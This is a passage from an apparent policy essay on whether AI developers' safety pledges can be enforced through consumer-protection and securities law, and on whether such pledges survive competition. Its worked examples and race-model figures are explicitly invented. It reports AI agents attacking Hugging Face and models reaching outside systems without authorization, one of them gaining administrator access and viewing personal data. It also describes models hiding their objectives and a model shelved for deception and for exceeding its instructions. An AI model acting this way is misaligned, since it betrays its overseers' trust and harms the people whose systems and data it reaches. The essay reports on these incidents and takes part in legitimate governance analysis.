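Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In *People v ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The case lasted almost twenty years and ended in a $305 million settlement. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to treat the marketing of opioid painkillers as a public nuisance.

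Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He is also asking for restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as Xinhua reported. The size of that penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, it would come to

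80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

If the court instead counted a million Californians who each read a misleading assurance, the same formula would give $5 billion. California courts have sometimes accepted large counts. In *People v Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

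OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other labs have the same problem, that may bear on whether OpenAI was careless, but it wouldn't make a false assurance true. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on California's claims or those of the other states.

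### Complying by promising less

Like SB 53, deception law gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that runs dangerous experiments hasn't deceived anyone if it makes no claims about them, but a more careful rival commits deception if it promises constant oversight and misses one night.

Gateway's original policy promised never to give anyone information about young children. By July 2003 the company had replaced this with a statement that it didn't knowingly collect information *from* children, which left it free to share what parents had told it about their children. The FTC's settlement limited what Gateway could do with the old data but let the company keep a weaker policy for new customers.

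In the earlier test, deception law raises qL but barely affects A, the cost of amending a pledge openly. It works best against a company that keeps advertising a safeguard after dropping it, and poses little risk to one that announces the change in advance.

The FTC's unfairness power could cover part of the gap because it applies to conduct. In *FTC v Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the agency to use it against a hotel group after hackers exploited the group's weak computer security to steal customers' data. But in *LabMD v FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a laboratory to make its data security reasonable, because the order didn't specify how. Regulators would face the same difficulty if they ordered a developer to make its testing "safe".

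Despite these limits, an enforcer that can act without the developer's permission is very valuable. Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their claims because the merger agreement hadn't given them the right to sue, but a state attorney general doesn't need a contract to grant that right. The developer also can't choose a friendlier enforcer or dismiss the one it has. There are also many state attorneys general. In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama issued its own subpoena.

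Investigators can also learn things that a developer hasn't published. According to the state, OpenAI told California's investigators about dozens of losses of control that it hadn't made public. Bonta complains that OpenAI otherwise gave his office mostly public material and redacted documents, so a subpoena is weaker than an embedded evaluator's daily access. But a developer can't end an investigation by declining to renew a contract, as it can with an evaluator.

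### Wording that a regulator can use

A developer that wants to make its pledge enforceable can write it so that a consumer-protection agency could prove a breach. The examples in this table are invented, and a court might disagree with some of the assessments.

| Wording | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Puffery |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate." | An opinion, actionable if the company's leaders didn't believe it or had no basis for it |
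| "Our monitoring is robust." | Uncertain, and dependent on the surrounding text |
| "A person reviews every serious alert within one hour." | A factual claim that the company's records can disprove |
| "We will give outside testers 30 days with each model before release." | False if the company releases a model sooner while the promise stands |
| "We will give customers 90 days' notice before weakening this policy." | A separate promise, which a quiet change would break |

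Even when a promise is worded exactly, the regulator must also show that it mattered to customers. The developer can make this easier by putting the promise in its sales material and terms of service, and by telling customers that they may rely on it. It could also charge more for models that outsiders have tested, since the FTC accepts a higher price as evidence that a feature is material.

To deal with open amendments, the developer could promise each customer that the policy in force when they sign will apply until their contract ends. If it then weakened the policy for everyone, it would change the rules for customers who had already paid, much as Gateway did. With three-year contracts, some customers would keep the old protections for up to three years after the change. A developer can't easily run two sets of safety tests on the same model, so it might have to keep the stricter set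 for everyone.

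## Securities law as an enforcer of safety promises

A developer's shareholders have more reason than its customers to care how it tests unreleased models, because one bad accident could wipe out much of their shares' value. American securities law lets investors sue a company that misled them about something important to the share price.

### Fraud and false registration statements

Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942, bans fraud in the purchase or sale of securities. An investor who sues under it has to prove that:

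- the company made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important
- it did so knowingly or recklessly, which lawyers call scienter
- the statement was connected with a purchase or sale of securities
- the investor relied on it
- the investor lost money
- the falsehood caused the loss.

Few shareholders read company reports, so most would struggle to prove individually that they relied on them. In *Basic v Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let investors presume that the price in an efficient market reflects a company's public statements, and that anyone who buys at that price therefore relies on them. This presumption makes large class actions possible.

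Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, which includes the prospectus and which a company files before it sells shares to the public. Investors need to show only that the registration statement contained a material falsehood, or omitted something material, when it took effect.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any public statement that could affect the share price, including a policy on a website | The registration statement |
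| Who can sue | People who bought or sold shares while the falsehood affected the price | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering |
| State of mind | Knowledge or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company; directors and underwriters have a defense if they investigated with reasonable care |
| What they recover | The loss the falsehood caused, with a cap based on the average price over the next 90 days | The fall from the price they paid or the offer price, whichever is lower, minus any part with another cause |
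| Deadline | Two years from discovery, and five from the violation | One year from discovery, and three from the offering |

Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its investors were mostly large firms and employees. They could already sue for fraud, but they had no public market price to rely on and no registration statement to sue over. Now any buyer can join a class action. Suppose someone bought a share on the market for $95 after the offering at $83. If the share is worth $75 when she sues under Section 11, she can claim at most $8, because the law counts only the fall from $83. If it is worth more than $83, she can claim nothing.

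Section 11 claims also get harder with time. In *Slack v Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that investors must trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. Tracing becomes difficult once insiders' older, unregistered shares enter the same market.

In 1995, Congress gave companies some protection for their predictions. A listed company generally isn't liable to private investors for a forward-looking statement if it labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that it knew the statement was false. But the statute excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic can't use this safe harbor for promises in its prospectus. It can still use an older, judge-made rule that specific warnings may make a prediction immaterial. Neither rule protects a false statement about what the company has already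 done.

### When courts treat a promise as an aspiration

The health insurer Cigna published a code of ethics stressing the importance of obeying the law, and told investors that it had policies for complying with Medicare rules. In January 2016 regulators stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures, and its shares fell. Shareholders sued. In *Singh v Cigna* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York called the code "a textbook example of 'puffery'" and the lawsuit "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud".

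The appeals court that covers California reached a similar result in *Retail Wholesale v Hewlett-Packard* (2017). Hewlett-Packard had promoted its ethics code before its chief executive resigned over false expense reports and his relationship with a contractor. The court held that the code was aspirational and didn't imply that everyone at the company followed it. Since listed companies must disclose whether they have such a code, a contrary ruling could have turned almost any executive misconduct into fraud.

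The Goldman Sachs litigation shows that a lawsuit over general assurances can last for years and still fail. The bank had told investors, "Our clients' interests always come first." In April 2010 the SEC accused it of selling clients an investment without disclosing that a hedge fund betting against the investment had helped design it. Goldman's shares fell about 13% that day. Investors argued that the bank's assurances had kept the price from falling earlier. In 2021 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic the assurances were, because a price drop after news of a specific scandal is weak evidence that a vague statement had propped up the price. Two years later, the appeals court ended the class action.

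Investors have had more success suing over statements about physical safety when those statements described something measurable. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that its injury rate was lower than the industry average. After an explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010, investors alleged that the company had understated its injuries. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2012, and it settled for $265 million.

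After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, investors alleged that BP had said a new safety system covered its operations without explaining that it excluded rigs owned by contractors, such as the one that exploded. A judge allowed that part of the case to continue. But in *Ludlow v BP* (2015), an appeals court refused to let investors who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a class, because their method of calculating losses would have compensated people who might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. An AI developer's investors could face the same problem after a catastrophe, since many of them knowingly bought into a dangerous business.

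Courts have drawn the same distinction in cases about new technology. Daily Journal describes a lawsuit in which a court dismissed the word "superhuman" as vague optimism but held that references to "objective numbers" about a low risk of injury were actionable, although the lawsuit failed.

As under consumer law, a safety statement is most useful if someone could disprove it from records. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mixes checkable rules, such as those on the timing and contents of the company's risk reports, with recommendations for the whole industry. An investor would have a much better case over a missing report than over an unmet recommendation.

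In *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis. For an AI developer, those facts could include a warning from its own testers.

### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic gave investors an unusually large number of warnings. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in its 335-page filing, compared with 38 for SpaceX, a rival AI developer. Anthropic warned that its safeguards might fail to prevent misuse and AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

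Some warnings concern the conflict between safety and business. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company's success depends largely on building the best models, and that its safety measures may not keep pace with them. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic also wrote that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". No single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

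On the cover of its filing, Anthropic reminds buyers that its directors must weigh profit against its mission. An investor who loses money because Anthropic delayed a model will struggle to argue that they weren't warned. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but will carry out the rest of Amodei's plan to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

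Warnings like these reduce later liability. They make it harder to show that a vague assurance misled anyone, because courts read the assurance together with the warnings around it. They can also lower the share price in advance. If investors already expect a safeguard to fail, the shares may fall less when it does, so shareholders have a smaller loss to recover.

But a company can't describe a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. In March 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, did not disclose the bug and told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 an appeals court let investors sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic seems to have learned this lesson. Mills reported that the company disclosed that four models had accessed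 outside systems without authorization, and that one of them had obtained administrator access and viewed someone's personal information.

### Lawsuits over AI claims

The SEC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned companies that claimed to have technology they lacked, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about how often its drive-through ordering system needed human help, and Presto settled without a fine. Three months later the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were making by hand.

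Private lawsuits follow a similar pattern. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) counted 51 AI-related class actions since 2020, 33 of which alleged AI washing. Others alleged that companies had hidden AI's risks or limitations.

The cases closest to a frontier safety promise involve driverless cars. General Motors' Cruise business must face a narrowed lawsuit over its statements about its vehicles, according to Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026). As of early December 2026, no investor appears to have sued a frontier developer for breaking its safety framework.

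Two lawsuits from November 2026 are related but are not clear exceptions. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies over models that escaped human control, but it relies on California's unfair-competition law rather than securities law. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a shareholder suit against Alphabet's directors that mainly concerns the use of creative works, images and voiceprints as training data.

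### A skipped test

Suppose a listed developer writes in its February annual report, "We run the Harbor sabotage test on every model before release." In May it skips Harbor to release a model ahead of a rival, which earns it an extra $300 million. It repeats the sentence in its August report. In November a newspaper reveals that the developer skipped the test, and its shares fall from $100 to $92. The company, the test and the figures are invented.

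Investors would probably file a class action within weeks. The D&O Diary's *AI Infrastructure Company Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) describes a real case with a similar sequence. Investors filed a class action against CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, on 12 January 2026, after a newspaper reported construction delays at its data centers and its shares fell.

The February sentence was true when the developer published it, so people who bought before August have a weak claim. Courts disagree about whether companies must ever update a true statement, and most recognize at most a narrow duty. The August sentence was false, so the strongest claims belong to people who bought between then and November and still held their shares when the news broke. Suppose they hold 100 million shares, all bought at $100 each.

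The developer would have trouble calling the sentence an aspiration, because it names a test and the models the test covers. The investors also avoid the mismatch in Goldman between a generic statement and specific news, because here the news directly contradicts the statement.

Proving scienter would be harder. The investors have a strong case if the chief executive approved skipping the test and then signed the August report, but they may lose if an engineer skipped it and told nobody. They need specific evidence at the start, because the 1995 law usually stops them from demanding internal documents until a judge has decided whether the case can proceed. An embedded evaluator's report or a former employee's account could supply that evidence.

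The investors then have to separate the effect of the news from everything else that moved the price. If all technology shares fell that day, an expert might attribute $3 of the $8 drop to the market and $5 to the skipped test, for a total loss of $500 million. But if the shares averaged $97 over the next 90 days, the statutory cap would limit damages to $3 a share, or $300 million in total.

Companies usually settle these suits for a small fraction of the claimed loss. A 10% settlement would be $30 million, and insurers might pay much of it. If the developer had seen a 40% chance of this outcome in May, the expected penalty, qL, would have been $12 million, far below its gain, G, of $300 million. Even if it had stood to pay the full $300 million, the expected penalty would have been only $120 million. Executives who own many shares might still hesitate, because they would lose money when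 the share price fell from $100.

The case would end without anyone running Harbor on the model. The settlement would go to people who had bought shares at an inflated price, not to anyone the model had harmed, and other shareholders would bear whatever insurance didn't cover.

The developer would face more legal risk if it had skipped Harbor before its initial offering and put the same sentence in its prospectus. Investors suing under Section 11 wouldn't have to prove that anyone knew the sentence was false. To avoid liability, the directors and underwriters would have to show that they had investigated, which gives underwriters a reason to ask for the test records before they sell the shares.

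### Investors and everyone else

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus considers harms only as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out what its products could do to other people. For example, it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Securities law encourages this selection because its standard for disclosure is what matters to an investor. A small risk of killing thousands of people might barely affect the share price if the company expects to pay little of the cost.

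Securities law, like consumer law, can reward silence. In *Macquarie v Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company isn't liable under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 for pure silence, only for omissions that make its other statements misleading. The State of AI argued that describing the danger in a prospectus as bluntly as Anthropic's staff do would give every plaintiff's lawyer a damaging document. Chakravorti pointed out that Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Section 11 leaves less room for silence, because SEC rules require a registration statement to discuss the main risks of the investment.

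Caution can also create legal risk. If Anthropic's shares had fallen sharply after it announced its release pause, investors might have argued that the prospectus led them to expect no slowdown unless rivals slowed down too. Anthropic would have a good defense if it decided on the pause after the offering, because Section 11 liability depends on whether the registration statement was false or misleading when it took effect. In *Santa Fe v Green* (1977), the Supreme Court also held that unfair treatment of shareholders isn't securities fraud without deception or manipulation. So a developer can pause for safety without breaking securities law, but it has to be careful about promising release dates while privately considering a delay.

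The best reply to the mismatch is that regulators, customers and journalists can read the same filings as shareholders, and an attorney general can use an admission in one to show that the company knew about a danger. Some investors also want more safety than the market demands. New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, whose office helps manage the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to postpone its offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*.

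Listing also protects more employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against staff who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, whether to a supervisor or a federal agency. Staff don't have to work on safety to be protected, as they do under California's SB 53. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of what it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a test and told investors otherwise can therefore report it with legal protection and may receive a reward.

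Founders can make better use of these rules by turning a promise into a regular report of past facts. Each quarter, a listed developer could state how many models it released, which tests it ran on each, and which it skipped. The chief executive and chief financial officer must already certify quarterly reports, and the safe harbor for predictions doesn't cover statements about completed tests. The developer could drop the list, but anyone comparing two reports would notice.

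## Whether a pledge made alone can survive competition

Courts and regulators can punish a developer for lying about a safety test, but usually not for announcing that it will stop running the test. Skeptics about voluntary pledges think competition will sooner or later push every frontier developer to make that kind of announcement. Their argument has five premises:

1. Keeping a safety pledge costs a developer time.
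2. Lost time costs it capital, staff and influence.
3. Its rivals won't wait.
4. Stopping alone may not make the world safer, so even a developer that cares about safety has a reason to carry on.
5. The developer can change its own rules.

One argument is that a developer will drop its pledge when the pledge starts to matter. In terms of the earlier test, competition raises what a developer gains by escaping the pledge (G), while what it loses by amending the pledge openly (A) stays low.

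### What restraint costs

Restraint can be slow and expensive. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. But some safeguards are affordable. In 2025 Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and it later described the costs of the full set of safeguards that included them as reasonable.

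A long pause would also strain a developer's finances. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its money so it could afford to stop training, but its roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments would now be hard to meet without new models to sell.

The effect on staff is less clear, because some people join a developer for its safety promises. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, acknowledged that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had played some role in recruiting such people. A developer that drops a pledge could therefore lose staff too.

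No rival has promised to wait for a developer that stops alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes pacing development through collective action among developers, combined with government intervention. OpenAI has also said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A leading rival might therefore join a collective slowdown even if it would not slow down for a single competitor.

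### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study whether it helps for one team to stop on its own. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability score and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins, so caution slows a team down. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance its AI works well and a 30% chance of disaster.

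A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that team A's capability is 0.2 higher than team B's, that enmity is 0.8, and that both teams know this. Team A chooses a safety level, s. To overtake it, B would have to set its own safety just below s − 0.2, which would also be roughly its expected payoff. If B lets A win, it expects 0.2s, because A succeeds with probability s and B values that success at 0.2. B therefore stays behind if

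0.2s ≥ s − 0.2, which means s ≤ 0.25

Team A chooses a safety level of 0.25, the highest at which B won't try to overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 75%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.6, A could choose a safety level of 0.75.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't include pledges in their model, but it is easy to add one. Suppose A has bound itself to full safety. B can now win with a safety level just under 0.8, which it prefers to losing. A's pledge therefore cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to about 20%, even though A loses the race. But it also lowers A's own expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2), so A will amend the pledge if it can.

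This result depends on B fearing a disaster as much as A does. Suppose B underestimates the danger and sets its safety level at 0.1 whatever A does. If A keeps its pledge, B wins and the chance of disaster is 90%. If A drops the pledge, it can win with a safety level just under 0.3, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 70%. A developer that wants to justify staying in the race therefore has to show that its rivals are reckless as well as fast.

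The model assumes a single race with one winner and leaves out customers, laws and second chances. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a reputation for caution can help them sell. The percentages illustrate incentives and aren't estimates of real risk.

Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger in their model was lowest when no team knew anyone's capability, including its own. In the example, A cuts its safety so far because both teams know the race is close. An outside monitor's report on how fast a developer is improving could likewise lead its rivals to cut safety.

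### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best real test of the skeptics' argument. Its first version, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. If tests showed that a model was close to the next danger level and the safeguards weren't ready, training had to stop until they were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

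Anthropic encouraged people to take the duty to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) seriously. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called that duty "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was "unilaterally adopting". When a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". According to Mowshowitz, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast.

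In March 2025, Anthropic still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Thomas says that early discussion of something like the later rewrite had been widely accessible to staff since January, but that there was no single moment when the company decided to change course.

Version 3.0 removed the promise on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the original.

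| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic has no general duty to pause, but must explain in a Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risk |
| Money | Anthropic plans its finances to allow for a pause | No equivalent |
| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic defines each level before training models at the level below | Anthropic recommends safeguards for the whole industry and sets itself public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
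| Reporting | Anthropic publishes test results where possible | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

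Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that test results showing danger would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models had appeared by the time laboratory trials finished. Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND had described protecting model weights against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

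### A broken promise or a corrected mistake?

The best defense of Anthropic is that a company should openly change a rule it discovers is bad. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose binding rules wisely. A bad rule can also distort the evidence, because staff have a reason to find that a model is safe if admitting it is dangerous would force the company to stop.

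GovAI, a research organization, considered three options for Anthropic. The first was to keep the promise and pause when necessary, which Anthropic said would have made it lose its influence on safety. The second was to keep the promise formally but rely on an exception, added in 2024, that applied when a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. This would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third, which GovAI thought best, was to drop the promise and explain why.

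GovAI's first reaction had been rather negative, and it still had concerns. It thought a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that admitting unacceptable risk in a Risk Report while defending a release would not cause the same alarm. It also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models. Version 3.0 does require the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead rests largely on other developers' models being dangerous anyway.

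Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he still calls it a broken promise because people relied on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, says Anthropic and its staff used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas disputes parts of this but accepts that the company and many employees, including himself, made the promise sound more ironclad than it was and showed "pretty poor judgement".

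Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for removing its central promise, to pause if it couldn't meet its safeguards, are better than others. The company did learn that its tests were ambiguous, since it had expected clearer results. But it already knew that future safeguards would be difficult. In 2023 it wrote that meeting the higher levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs", and it promised to pause if they didn't come. It could also foresee competition, and in a footnote to the original policy it rejected rivals' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. In the same policy, Anthropic said to expect mostly "incremental" updates, and removing the central promise went well beyond that.

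Whether or not the change was wise, it went much as the skeptics would predict. The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, the damage to Anthropic's reputation was bearable, and Anthropic dropped the promise before it had ever required a pause.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers do sometimes hold back a model despite competition, though. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model would also go beyond its instructions without checking back.

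An earlier pledge may have contributed to the decision, since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against deception in some models. But Jain spoke of a "bar", OpenAI already considered the framework outdated, and there is little public evidence that a particular clause forced the decision. It is also unclear whether the nonprofit's safety committee, which had requested delays to earlier models, was involved.

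OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another incident would have been especially damaging while California and the Federal Trade Commission were investigating the company. Politicians had been pressing OpenAI too. TechSpot noted that its slowdown in August came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down.

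Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was still a sacrifice for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Most likely, OpenAI's safety staff judged the model unfit for release, and the company's commercial interests made that judgment easier to accept.

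### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic took a riskier stand in the same week that it dropped its duty to pause. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying by a foreign adversary.

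Anthropic did have an earlier commitment in this case, because its terms already excluded both uses. But it could have waived those terms at any time, and the government was pressing it to do so. The terms gave Anthropic a position to defend, and its leaders defended it because they judged at the time that it was right. Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

Commercial interest is a weaker explanation. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, which was small next to Anthropic's revenue, then running at about $14 billion a year. But the designation also threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors, and the company later told a court that it could lose billions of dollars. The dispute won Anthropic admirers, and downloads of the Claude app surged, but the company could hardly have counted on that.

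Anthropic's refusal is hard for skeptics to explain because most of their premises applied to it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, although it said that agreement contained similar limits. Refusing could not keep AI out of the military, and Anthropic's leaders had just argued, in discussing a pause, that restraint by one company achieves little. They still refused, when they could have used that argument to justify accepting.

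Refusing the Pentagon put revenue at risk but let Anthropic keep training better models, while a long pause in training would have made it lose its place at the frontier. The skeptics' argument is strongest when a pledge threatens that place.

Mowshowitz sees "a lot more hope" in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later. Anthropic's conduct since then partly supports him. On 30 November 2026, nine months after removing the duty to pause, it paused the general release of new advanced models. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Less than a week into the pause, it was too early to tell whether it would meet those conditions.

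### What a company can't undo

A company can bind itself by choosing an arrangement that it can't later undo. OpenAI's irrevocable license for its gpt-oss models, for example, holds even if a competitor builds a business on them. A developer can also sign a contract that an outsider can enforce, or give a veto to trustees it can't replace.

These examples don't show that a promise to pause would survive. No frontier developer is known to have put a general duty to stop training into a form that it can't amend alone. If one did, a large enough G might still lead it to break the promise and accept the penalty.

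A promise that a company can amend alone can still bind it, in the sense of having some effect on what it does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pushed the company to build better filters, and GovAI pointed out that the rewrite of the policy didn't lower any existing protections. Public promises also make a reversal embarrassing, which may have helped Anthropic's leaders hold out against the Pentagon.

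But the weaker claim is right if "bind" means holding a company to a promise after its leaders decide that keeping it is a mistake. They can amend the promise, and will if G is greater than A. Anthropic's limits on military use don't contradict this, because its leaders never wanted to drop them. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model doesn't either, because the company could have changed its standard. Both cases are evidence about the judgment of the people in charge, and a founding commitment is supposed to work even when that judgment changes.

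If Anthropic's trust had held a veto over changes to the RSP, the company would first have had to persuade the trustees, who have no financial stake in it, that pausing alone would make the world less safe. They might or might not have agreed.

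## Pledges that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it didn't want to stop while its rivals carried on. A conditional pledge is meant to solve this problem. The developer promises to act only if named rivals make or keep the same promise, so it never has to fall behind alone.

### How a condition lowers the gain from breaking

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to hold back a new model for three months of testing. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them in billions of dollars, after subtracting what they expect to lose from accidents. The figures are invented.

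| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| A releases | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing too and nothing by delaying, so its gain from breaking a pledge to delay, G, is 4. If B delays, A gets 7 by releasing and 6 by delaying, so G is only 1. An unconditional pledge therefore has to withstand a G of 4, while a conditional pledge that applies only when B delays has to withstand a G of 1.

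But G is still above zero. Without a penalty, each developer does better by releasing, whether or not its rival does, so both release and get 4, although both would prefer the 6 they would get by delaying. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to AI developers. Exchanging promises changes nothing unless the expected penalty for breaking them is more than 1. With an expected penalty of 2, A would get 5 by releasing while its rival delays and 6 by delaying too, so it keeps its promise.

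The rival can impose the penalty itself. If the developers face this choice every quarter and one breach ends the agreement, a developer that cheats gains 1 in the first quarter and loses 2 in every later one. A notice period also helps, because if A must announce its exit 90 days ahead, B can resume at the same time and A's payoff falls from 6 to 4.

Neither deterrent works if the first lead is decisive, perhaps because one developer's model improves its successors so fast that the other never catches up. A condition is also useless when most of the benefit comes from getting ahead. For example, if releasing alone were worth 10, G would be 4 even against a rival that kept its promise.

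### How many rivals, and how to check them

A conditional pledge among more than two developers has to specify how many must join before it takes effect. Treaties do this with entry-into-force thresholds. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals in 1986, and it took effect in 1989. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 listed countries and has never entered into force.

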